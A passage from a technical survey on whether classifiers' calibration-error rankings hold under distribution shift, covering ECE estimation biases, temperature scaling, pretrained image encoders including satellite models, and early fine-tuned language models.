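This chain connects ECE to error on ID data (with correlation $a$), ID error to shifted error ($b$), and error to ECE on the shifted data ($c$). If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects the two ECEs, the correlation between them is the product $abc$. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are both 0.8. If $b$ is 0.99, as on the shifts where accuracy falls on a line, the correlation between the ECEs is 0.63. If $b$ is 0.49, the 2022 average, it is only 0.31. If $a$ is instead −0.5 and $b$ is 0.99, the correlation is −0.40, so the same mechanism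 tends to reverse the ranking.

The last case resembles the reversal by size, because within many families accuracy affects the calibration ranking in opposite directions on clean images and under heavy corruption. Training time can have a similar effect on clean images. The BiT model with more training had a worse ECE than the one with less training, but a lower error rate (0.176 against 0.232). Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned every architecture for both 10 and 100 passes through the data, so their pool may contain many pairs like this, which would lower their correlation. They did not test this.

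Accuracy does not seem to explain the whole 2021 result. Besides ECE, Minderer and colleagues calculated the Brier score and the log-likelihood, which both depend heavily on accuracy. They fitted a straight line that predicted each score from classification error and examined the residuals. The relationships between families stayed largely the same, so the leading families had better probabilities than expected from their accuracy alone.

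The link between accuracy and ECE also depends on which models are in the pool. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* found it only among the more accurate networks. Among the 1,000 most accurate, networks with a low ECE on clean images also classified corrupted images more accurately, but for some corruptions, such as snow, this second link disappeared when the pool was widened to the top 4,000.

Wenzel and colleagues report that ECE correlates with classification error on ID data, although their factor analysis put calibration on a separate factor. They also found that ID calibration did not predict accuracy under shift, so in their pool the relationship seems to be lost somewhere between the ID scores and the shifted ones.

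### Training error and the generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer a reason why accuracy and calibration go together in some pools and not in others. They split calibration error on test data into two parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

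The first part is the calibration error on the training data, and the second is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality is true of any two numbers. The interesting claims are empirical. One is that neural networks trained with the standard loss function are almost perfectly calibrated on their own training data, even while they still get many of those examples wrong. The other is that the calibration gap is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, which is the difference between test error and training error. Together they imply that

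$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim \bigl|\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

To test these claims, the researchers used CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million artificial images that imitate CIFAR-10. The set was large enough to train some networks without repeating an image, while others saw the same 10,000 images a hundred times. They tried six kinds of architecture, first on telling cars from trucks and then on all ten classes.

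When a vision transformer was trained on a small fixed set of images, a gap opened between its training and test ECE as it memorised the set. Early in training, its test error was above 0.20, but its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images. Later, its training error and training ECE approached zero, while its test ECE rose until it was close to its test error. A network trained on new images throughout had a test ECE of about 0.05 or less across a wide range of test errors.

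ECE therefore rises with test error among networks that have memorised their training data, but the two are nearly unrelated among networks that have not. Whether accuracy appears to cause good calibration may then depend on which kind of network makes up most of the pool. Carrell and colleagues say that neither of their claims is universal.

Their training and test images always came from the same source, so the experiments contain no evidence about distribution shift. A short calculation shows when the bound would still hold. If a network is calibrated on its training data, its mean confidence there equals its training accuracy. Suppose it is overconfident in every bin on shifted data, so that its ECE is $\text{conf}' - \text{acc}'$. The bound then requires

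$$\text{conf}' - \text{acc}' \le \text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}', \quad \text{or simply} \quad \text{conf}' \le \text{conf}_{\text{train}}.$$

The bound holds for an overconfident network as long as the network is no more confident on the shifted data than on the training data. Most shifts probably meet this condition. An underconfident network can break the bound because its ECE comes from confidence that is too low.

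But a valid bound can still be useless for ranking networks by calibration. If two networks both have a training accuracy of 0.98, and under shift their accuracies fall to 0.60 and 0.65, their ECEs can be at most 0.38 and 0.33. The first network could still have the lower ECE, for example 0.10 against 0.25. The ranking depends on how far each network's confidence falls under shift, which can't be determined from its training error or ID test error.

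### Two biases in binned ECE

So far, this comparison has taken the ECE values at face value. They are estimates, and two biases pull them in opposite directions.

The first bias comes from sorting predictions into bins, and it always makes the estimate too low. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of predictions with confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, and 70% of each group are correct. Each confidence is off by 0.1, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins reduce this bias.

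The second bias comes from having few predictions in each bin, and it always makes the estimate too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.8, it won't always get exactly eight right. The observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.01 for 1,000 answers. ECE adds up absolute distances, so these chance errors can't cancel between bins. Narrower bins make this bias worse. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound for each of the two biases and adds them to bound the total.

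Minderer and colleagues work out the second bias for a version of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, which makes the mathematics easier. Let $A$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. With $n_i$ predictions in bin $i$, the expected value of the squared observed gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed gap, and that variance is the bias:

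$$\text{bias}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr).$$

Because of the $1/n_i$ factor, halving the test set doubles the bias, and doubling the number of bins roughly doubles it too. The variance $\mathbb{V}[A]$ equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for an accuracy of $\alpha$, so it is 0.25 when half the answers in a bin are correct and 0.09 when 90% are. The covariance is larger when the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which lowers the bias further. An accurate model therefore has a smaller bias than an inaccurate one on the same images, as long as both get more than half of them right and the bins are narrow enough.

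The number of bins used to compute ECE can change whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for BiT models of different sizes, with different amounts and lengths of pretraining, after temperature scaling. The points lay close to a straight line, but whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. Adding bins increases the bias in ECE most for the inaccurate models, which tilts the line upwards.

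*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* shows that this matters most after temperature scaling. Before scaling, ECE depended only moderately on the number of bins, and it ranked the networks in much the same way as most other measures of calibration. After scaling, ECE roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose about fivefold with 500, and the two resulting rankings hardly agreed. Scaling removes most of the real calibration error, leaving largely bias and noise. This complicates the 2021 ranking, which became clearer when every model was scaled first.

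Even so, the metric probably doesn't explain the 2021 result, because the same model families ranked best under other variants of ECE and under scores that need no bins. Its effect on the 2022 result is unknown. Wenzel and colleagues used ten bins, which keeps the second bias small but makes it easier for errors to cancel within a bin.

The choice of metric can also change the ranking when only two models are compared. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments with heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling worsened ECE from severity 4 onwards but still improved the log-likelihood at severity 5.

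### Large clean test sets and small shifted ones

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured these biases by simulation. They fitted curves to the predictions of real image classifiers and drew artificial test sets of various sizes from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The standard estimate was most biased when the true error was smallest. They needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a true error of 0.02 reliably, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 0.10.

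They also used the estimates to choose between three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. They chose the best method for three networks when they used ECE with the usual bins, and for seven when they used their own version of ECE. Their version puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This test had no distribution shift, so ordinary ECE can misrank methods even on ID data.

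Small test sets add random variation to ECE as well as bias. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives an example with a language model and 771 questions designed to reveal gender bias. In random samples of 50 questions, the average ECE was 0.263, with a standard deviation of 0.038. In samples of 500, the average was 0.240 and the standard deviation 0.008. The 0.008 is too low, because samples of 500 from only 771 questions overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013 for a new set of 500 questions, which is larger than the ECE difference between many of the image models that researchers rank.

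This is a particular problem for studies of distribution shift, because the shifted test set is often the smaller one. Minderer and colleagues had 40,000 clean ImageNet images but only 7,500 in ImageNet-A. With 100 bins, that is 400 images per bin for the clean set and 75 for ImageNet-A. In an invented example, two models each have the same accuracy and calibration on both sets. Model R is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of about 0.50, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model S is right 90% of the time, with a confidence of about 0.93.

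| Model | True ECE | Expected estimate, 40,000 images | Expected estimate, 7,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| S | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

R is correctly ranked ahead on the large set but falls behind on the small one, although neither model has changed. Noise inflates R's estimate more on the small set because R has lower accuracy and no real calibration error. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) confirms that the estimate generally falls as the test set grows, and that it falls fastest for well-calibrated models.

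Reversals like this should be less common among models with similar accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias depended more on the dataset than on the architecture, so models ranked on the same dataset share much of it. The bias mainly distorts comparisons between datasets, such as a claim that one model's ECE tripled under shift while another's only doubled.

A researcher can remove the effect of test-set size by drawing random subsets of the clean images, each the same size as the shifted set, and using the same number of equally filled bins for both. Repeating the draw shows how often two models swap ranks in calibration between clean subsets by chance. If they swap often, a swap under shift isn't evidence that the shift caused it.

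Equal sizes do not remove the part of the bias that depends on accuracy, which usually changes under shift. Removing that part requires a different estimator. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes one that compares the predicted and actual distributions of labels without bins. It depends less on how a model's predictions are spread out. In the paper's experiments, it ranked models more consistently than earlier measures and was more robust to distribution shift. None of the three large studies used such a measure, so it is unclear how many of the reversals they found would remain if they had.

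## 2023 to 2026: Large pretrained image models keep some rankings and reverse others

Developers of image classifiers now usually start with a large network that someone else has pretrained on a huge image collection, often called a foundation model. They either fine-tune it for their task or train a small classifier on top. Four studies from 2023 to 2026 measured how well such models are calibrated under shift. Pretrained models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch both before and after a shift, but the rankings among pretrained models, and among the methods for calibrating them, were much less stable.

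### Pretraining against training from scratch

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* has the broadest comparison, covering eight tasks with real shifts. These include grading breast density on mammograms from unfamiliar scanners and grading diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs from other countries. For each task, the researchers trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four pretrained ones, or five if the task was medical. They repeated this with each of five loss functions, producing 420 models.

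The fine-tuned models had lower calibration error than models trained from scratch on both in-distribution and shifted data, regardless of the calibration method applied afterwards. Model size does not explain the difference, since a vision transformer fine-tuned from DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, was better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch. Larger models trained from scratch also tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones.

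This order probably holds because the gap is so wide that it can remain even if calibration worsens much more in one group than in the other. When the researchers combined models into ensembles, the two groups' calibration errors were on quite different scales. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate, which may account for part of their lead. The results are averages over several architectures, so they don't show that every fine-tuned model beat every model trained from scratch.

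In practice, the harder choice is which pretrained network to use. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks with between 3 million and 600 million parameters. They used five datasets, each with several domains, and kept one domain from each for testing. On PACS, for example, they trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches and tested on paintings.

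ECE on the unseen domain fell as the networks got larger, almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Pretraining on more images lowered it further. The exceptions were VGG, an older convolutional family, and MLP-Mixer. The MLP-Mixer result is surprising because it was one of the two best-calibrated families in the 2021 study. The models in that study were pretrained differently and fine-tuned on ImageNet, so a family's good calibration may not carry over to a new training task.

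EfficientNets came from an automated search for designs that score well in validation, and the best one had the fourth-highest ImageNet accuracy in the pool, 86.1%. After fine-tuning, however, EfficientNets were less accurate on the unseen domains than expected from their ImageNet scores, and badly calibrated there. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that the design is overfitted to ImageNet. RegNets, whose designers searched for general design rules instead of one best network, did not have this problem.

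Anyone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would therefore overrate EfficientNets. Naganuma and colleagues report only accuracy for ID data and ECE only for the unseen domains, so it is unknown whether choosing by ID calibration would work better. In the 2021 study, larger models within a family were usually slightly worse calibrated on clean images. If that were also true here, choosing by ID calibration would favour the smaller networks, which are worse calibrated under shift.

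The benefit of size also seems to depend on how a model was trained. Larger networks did better in the pool of 100 fine-tuned models and worse among the models trained from scratch in the other study. This may be because a large network trained from scratch on a limited dataset memorises it and becomes overconfident, as in the experiments of Carrell and colleagues. That is only a guess, because the two studies used mostly different data. Size did not help every pretrained model either, since ECE rose with size in the three CLIP models that Naganuma and colleagues tested without fine-tuning.

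### Calibration methods that help under shift and hurt on familiar data

The 420-model comparison also ranked methods for correcting a trained model's confidence. The researchers tried temperature scaling and several more flexible methods, each with and without extra images. The extra images were photographs of textures such as fabric or bark, unrelated to any of the tasks. The researchers labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class, and added about one for every ten ordinary calibration images.

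The methods that used textures were the best calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, even for mammograms and tissue slides. On in-distribution data, however, they were sometimes much worse calibrated than the ordinary versions. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* reports this trade-off for the retinal, chest X-ray and tissue datasets, and for Living17 and Entity30, which test familiar categories with unfamiliar subtypes.

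Among the models trained from scratch, using textures made a statistically significant difference on both in-distribution and shifted data. Under shift, the methods that used textures did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the methods that didn't use them. Most of the reversal therefore came from these extra images, and the choice between temperature scaling and a more elaborate method mattered little.

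*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) offers an explanation based on a dataset's difficulty for a given model, defined as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. A calibration method minimises a loss that is close to zero for most right answers and much larger for wrong ones, so its best setting depends on the difficulty. Shifted data are usually more difficult, so they need a different setting from ID data.

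To test this, they took a 152-layer ResNet whose ImageNet calibration set had a difficulty of 0.27, meaning that the model got about 79% of the images right. They assembled easier and harder calibration sets from the same unaltered images, changing only the proportion that the model got wrong. They then fitted temperature scaling and one other method on each set and measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet images. Both methods did well when the set's difficulty was close to 0.27 and worse when it was very different.

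The invented two-class network D from the section on the 2019 study shows how this affects a ranking. On clean images, it is 88% accurate and its winning logit exceeds the other by 4. On corrupted images, it is 60% accurate and the difference is 3. The table gives its ECE at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Clean confidence | Clean ECE | Corrupted confidence | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
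| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 3.0 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 5.0 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 7.4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Calibration is best at a temperature of 2 on the clean images and 7.4 on the corrupted ones. Between those temperatures, every increase raises ECE on the clean images and lowers it on the corrupted ones. If each row were a competing calibration method, the rank correlation between clean and corrupted ECE would be −1. A method that applies one fixed temperature to both sets can therefore do better under shift only by giving up some calibration on clean data.

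The textures work in the same direction. If labels may be spread over several classes, the condition for the fitted temperature from the section on the 2019 study becomes

$$\sum_i\sum_k y_{ik}\,z_{ik} = \sum_i\sum_k q_{ik}\,z_{ik},$$

where $y_{ik}$ is the label weight of class $k$ for image $i$, and $z_{ik}$ and $q_{ik}$ are the logit and the scaled probability. For a texture, every label weight is the same, so it adds its average logit to the left side. The scaled probabilities favour the larger logits, so it adds more than that to the right side. To restore the balance, the temperature has to rise, whatever the textures look like. This may be why photographs of fabric help with mammograms.

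Suppose D also leads by 4 on the textures, and there is one texture for every ten clean images. The fitted temperature rises from 2 to about 2.4. ECE rises from zero to about 0.035 on clean images and falls from 0.22 to 0.18 on corrupted images.

Difficulty explains the direction of the change better than its size. Network E from the same example has the same accuracy as D on both sets of images, so the difficulty is the same for both. But D's best temperature goes from 2 to 7.4, while E's goes only from 3 to 4.9. How much the best temperature changes depends on how far the network's logits shrink, which can't be determined from its number of mistakes.

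Zou and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by fitting two calibrators, one on ordinary calibration data and one on a set with ten wrong answers for every right one, and mixing them. The ordinary calibrator's weight is the model's mean confidence on the new images divided by its mean confidence on the calibration set, which is close to 1 on ID data. They report better calibration on a range of shifted datasets and no loss of calibration on ID data. However, the method relies on confidence falling noticeably under shift, which may not happen in a badly overconfident network. D's mean confidence falls only from 0.88 to 0.82 when its accuracy drops by 28 points, so the ordinary calibrator would still get 93% of the weight.

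The order in which developers combine methods can also matter. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compares applying temperature scaling to each member of a three-model ensemble with applying it to the ensemble's averaged output. Scaling the members first always gave lower ECE under shift, but scaling the average gave lower ECE on ID data for five of the eight tasks. Averaging members that are already calibrated probably makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar images, and scaling afterwards removes that underconfidence. Adding textures often made the ensembles worse calibrated on both kinds of data, perhaps because it lowered their confidence too far.

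Satellite images give a more extreme example. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the simple classifier on top of each encoder with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible classifiers. This tripled ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, but roughly halved it under heavy simulated cloud. Choosing the classifier with the lower ECE on clean images would therefore have meant rejecting the one that was better calibrated under heavy cloud.

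### Models that start out underconfident

A model can also have such a margin without any calibration method. *Beyond Overconfidence* compares three older image classifiers (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. In plots of accuracy against confidence, the newer models were right more often than their confidence implied, while the older ones tended to be overconfident.

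The researchers then tested all six on 19 types of corruption at five severities. As severity increased, all six made more mistakes, but ECE rose steadily for the older models and fell for the newer ones. On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, ECE likewise rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

The signed gap shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin and ViT overconfident in every bin, so that their gaps on ImageNet are −0.094 and +0.038. If a shift widens both gaps by $w$, the two ECEs become

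$$|{-0.094} + w| \quad\text{and}\quad 0.038 + w,$$

which are equal when $w$ is 0.028. Any larger widening puts ConvNeXt ahead. Two overconfident models could not swap places if a shift widened both gaps equally, but an underconfident and an overconfident model can.

These two models would swap ranks on ImageNetV2 only if the fall in ConvNeXt's ECE and the rise in ViT's added up to more than 0.056. The published ranges put that total anywhere from 0.038 to 0.088, so the models may or may not have swapped. A swap is much more likely on ImageNet-A, the much harder set, where the older models' calibration got significantly worse while the newer models' ECE hardly changed and ConvNeXt's improved slightly.

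Before any shift, temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, which put ConvNeXt slightly ahead. The newer models also had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift after all of them were recalibrated on ImageNet. For this pair, the ranking after scaling was a better guide to calibration under shift than the ranking of the raw models. This is consistent with the 2021 study's advice to scale every model before comparing them, although a lead of 0.005 is weak evidence.

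But temperature scaling can also make calibration under shift worse. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence, and a shift then pushes it further towards overconfidence. Suppose a model's average confidence is $u$ below its accuracy on ID data, and recalibration adds $u$ to its confidence on every dataset. If a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy by $w$, the model's ECE is about $w$ with recalibration and $|w-u|$ without it. Recalibration therefore increases ECE under shift when $w$ is more than half of $u$.

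For ConvNeXt, half of $u$ is 0.047. No newer model's ECE fell by more than 0.037 on ImageNetV2, so recalibration should still have improved ConvNeXt's calibration there, and it did. On ImageNet-A, recalibration made ConvNeXt's calibration worse. Recalibration began to hurt EVA under a milder shift. Every method tested raised EVA's ECE at severities 4 and 5, with temperature scaling adding 0.018 and 0.034 respectively, and recalibration made EVA's calibration worse even on ImageNetV2. The older ResNet and ViT still benefited from recalibration on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

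The half-of-$u$ rule is rough. A temperature below 1 raises moderate confidences more than very high ones, and models give more moderate confidences on hard images, so harm can begin earlier than the rule implies.

Training methods that discourage high confidence have a similar effect. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* combined label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions. Before recalibration, models trained from scratch this way had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of models trained the ordinary way. For fine-tuned models, the combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on six tasks, but it made ID calibration worse on three of those. Recalibration removed nearly all the differences between training losses, as expected if the losses mainly set the overall level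 of confidence.

Underconfidence also seems to depend more on the particular training run than on the architecture. The Swin transformer in *Beyond Overconfidence* became worse calibrated under shift, like the other older models, but the Swin-B that Pinto and colleagues tested became better calibrated.

Fine-tuning on medical images removed the newer models' unusual behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, although ConvNeXt had been much worse calibrated than ViT on ImageNet. The ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, so its ECE values are very uncertain, but the convolutional networks also did better on the larger datasets.

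The researchers then corrupted the skin photographs in 15 ways. This time ECE rose along with the number of mistakes for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt's started low enough that it was still the lowest under shift. The researchers conclude that the falling ECE on ImageNet came from how the newer models were trained, particularly from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from their architecture. The EfficientNets fit this conclusion. In the 2021 study, some of them had also become better calibrated as ImageNet images got more corrupted, yet the family was badly calibrated after fine-tuning on other data.

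### Sixteen encoders for satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues published enough results to follow a whole ranking from clean to heavily corrupted images. They tested 16 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from everyday photographs. The last, RCF, uses random filters instead of learned ones. They left every encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top, so differences in calibration come from the encoders.

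The table lists the encoders from best to worst calibrated on clean images, with ECE averaged over four datasets. The last two columns are for severe sensor noise (severity 5) and motion blur (severity 4).

| Encoder | Learned from | Clean | Cloud 1 | Cloud 2 | Cloud 3 | Cloud 4 | Cloud 5 | Noise 5 | Blur 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Everyday | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
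| Panopticon | Satellite | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B/16 | Everyday | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Clay V1.5 | Satellite | 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| DINOv3-Sat | Satellite | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-Tiny | Satellite | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
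| TerraMind | Satellite | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | Everyday | 0.030 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| DOFA-Base | Satellite | 0.039 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-18 | Everyday | 0.039 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| RCF | Nothing | 0.039 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
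| OLMo-Base | Satellite | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| MobileNetV3 | Everyday | 0.044 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Everyday | 0.048 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Prithvi-v2-300 | Satellite | 0.062 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Swin-Tiny | Everyday | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

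Lehmann and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.04 between ECE on clean images and ECE at cloud severity 5. ViT-L/16 and Clay, for example, differ in ECE by 0.005 on clean images and by 0.38 under the heaviest cloud. The paper does not give Spearman correlations, but they can be calculated from the published ECE values.

| Spearman correlation with clean ECE | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Most severe in the table above |
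|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Cloud | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Sensor noise | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

With 16 encoders, a correlation has to exceed about 0.50 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation for the mildest blur is evidence that the order held. The correlation under heavy cloud is low partly because Swin-Tiny moves from last place to first. Without Swin-Tiny, the correlation at severity 5 rises from 0.10 to 0.33, which is still not significant.

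The formula from the previous section gives correlations close to those in the table. It uses $k$, the spread of the increases in calibration error divided by the spread of the initial errors, and $r$, the correlation between the increases and the initial errors. For ECE, $k$ is about 1 under the mildest blur and about 12 under the heaviest cloud, and $r$ is close to zero in both cases, so the formula gives correlations of about 0.7 and 0.1. A model's clean ECE had little bearing on how much its ECE rose, and under heavy cloud the increases varied so much more than the initial errors that the initial errors hardly affected the final ranking.

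The encoders' rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 were similar, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72, so measurement noise is not the main reason for the change in order. The clean ranking looks less stable. Without any shift, the calibration rankings from classifiers trained on 1% and 75% of the data had a Kendall correlation of only 0.28, compared with 0.75 for the accuracy rankings.

Results under the most severe conditions are also less informative about calibration than they seem. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.15 under the heaviest cloud and 0.08 under the heaviest noise. When an overconfident model gets almost everything wrong, its ECE is nearly the same as its mean confidence, so the ranking mostly shows which classifiers lower their confidence when they can no longer extract useful information from the images. That is useful to know, but nobody would choose a classifier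 for those conditions. Mild cloud is a more realistic test, and the ranking on clean images was still somewhat useful there.

The two groups of pretrained encoders ranked more consistently. Encoders pretrained on satellite images had a higher average ECE than those pretrained on everyday photographs in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. The difference ranged from 0.01 under the mildest blur to 0.31 under moderate noise. On the two datasets where every encoder received ordinary colour images, the satellite group had the higher average ECE in 14 combinations and tied in the other.

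On clean images, the satellite group had a slightly lower average ECE (0.034 against 0.038), and without Swin-Tiny the two averages are equal. A randomly chosen encoder trained on everyday photographs has a lower ECE than a randomly chosen one from the satellite group about 41% of the time on clean images and 82% of the time under the heaviest cloud, counting ties as half. The group order was stable from one shift to another, but the ranking on clean images did not predict it.

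To find the cause, Lehmann and colleagues compared each encoder's outputs for clean and corrupted copies of the same images, using a similarity score that is 1 when the overall arrangement of the images stays the same. The score averaged 0.82 for the satellite group and 0.61 for the other group. If an encoder's output hardly changes when an image degrades, the classifier on top receives nearly the same input, so its confidence hardly drops. On heavily displaced images, 14% of the satellite group's predictions were wrong but highly confident, compared with 6% of the other group's.

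Encoders with a higher similarity score also tended to have a larger increase in ECE. The correlation was positive in all 15 conditions, with a median of 0.39, but it was significant in only six, and the conditions share the same encoders, so the results are not independent. Panopticon is a clear exception, because its output changed about as little as the rest of its group's, yet it was the least overconfident of all the encoders. The groups also differ in architecture, size and training method. Everyday-photograph encoders are often pretrained on blurred and recoloured images, which may help them handle corruption. The satellite images may therefore have little to do with the difference.

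## Language models: from fine-tuned classifiers to general models, 2020 to 2026

Around 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on one labelled dataset for one task. This made in-distribution data easy to define, and researchers could test the model on a second dataset with the same task and possible answers. Models that were better calibrated on the first dataset stayed better calibrated on the second in some of these tests but not in others. General language models, which answer questions on almost any subject, have no single dataset that defines in-distribution data, so the result depends on what researchers count as familiar. The most detailed evidence comes from questions translated into many languages. Models' calibration rankings in English carry over quite well to French, Spanish and Portuguese, but hardly at all to Arabic, Korean or Swahili.

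### Four models on three pairs of datasets

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared two older kinds of network with two pretrained ones. The older ones, DA and ESIM, have 0.4 million and 4 million parameters. BERT and RoBERTa have about 110 million each and had already learned from large amounts of text. Desai and Durrett trained all four on one dataset for each of three tasks, then tested them on a related dataset:

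- In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is the familiar dataset, and MNLI has similar sentence pairs from several genres.
- In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. The familiar texts are questions from the website Quora, and the shifted ones are tweets.
- In commonsense reasoning, the model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a description. SWAG is the familiar dataset, and HellaSWAG is a harder version that exploits the weaknesses of pretrained models.

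The table gives the ECE of each model, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI (OOD) | Quora (ID) | Tweets (OOD) | SWAG (ID) | HellaSWAG (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.404 |
| ESIM | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.196 |
| BERT | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

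The rank correlations calculated from Desai and Durrett's figures, which they do not report themselves, are −0.6 from SNLI to MNLI, −0.4 from Quora to tweets and 0.8 from SWAG to HellaSWAG. With four models, even a perfect correlation would not be statistically significant, so the individual numbers matter more than the correlations.

The two older models were the best calibrated on SNLI but the worst on MNLI. DA's ECE on SNLI was 0.009 lower than RoBERTa's. On MNLI, DA's accuracy fell by 0.28 and its ECE rose by 0.078, while RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.12 and its ECE rose by 0.017.

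The order of the models by ECE also changed between the Quora questions and the tweets, but all four were within 0.014 of one another on the tweets, so they could hardly be ranked there. It is more surprising that BERT's ECE rose by 0.058 when its accuracy fell by only 0.026. BERT's best temperature was above 1 on both datasets, a sign of overconfidence, so its confidence probably rose on the tweets even as it made more mistakes.

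On the commonsense task, the models' calibration ranking was the same on SWAG and HellaSWAG, except that DA and ESIM swapped places. The two pretrained models were clearly better calibrated on both datasets, although BERT's accuracy dropped from 0.79 on SWAG to 0.34 on HellaSWAG.

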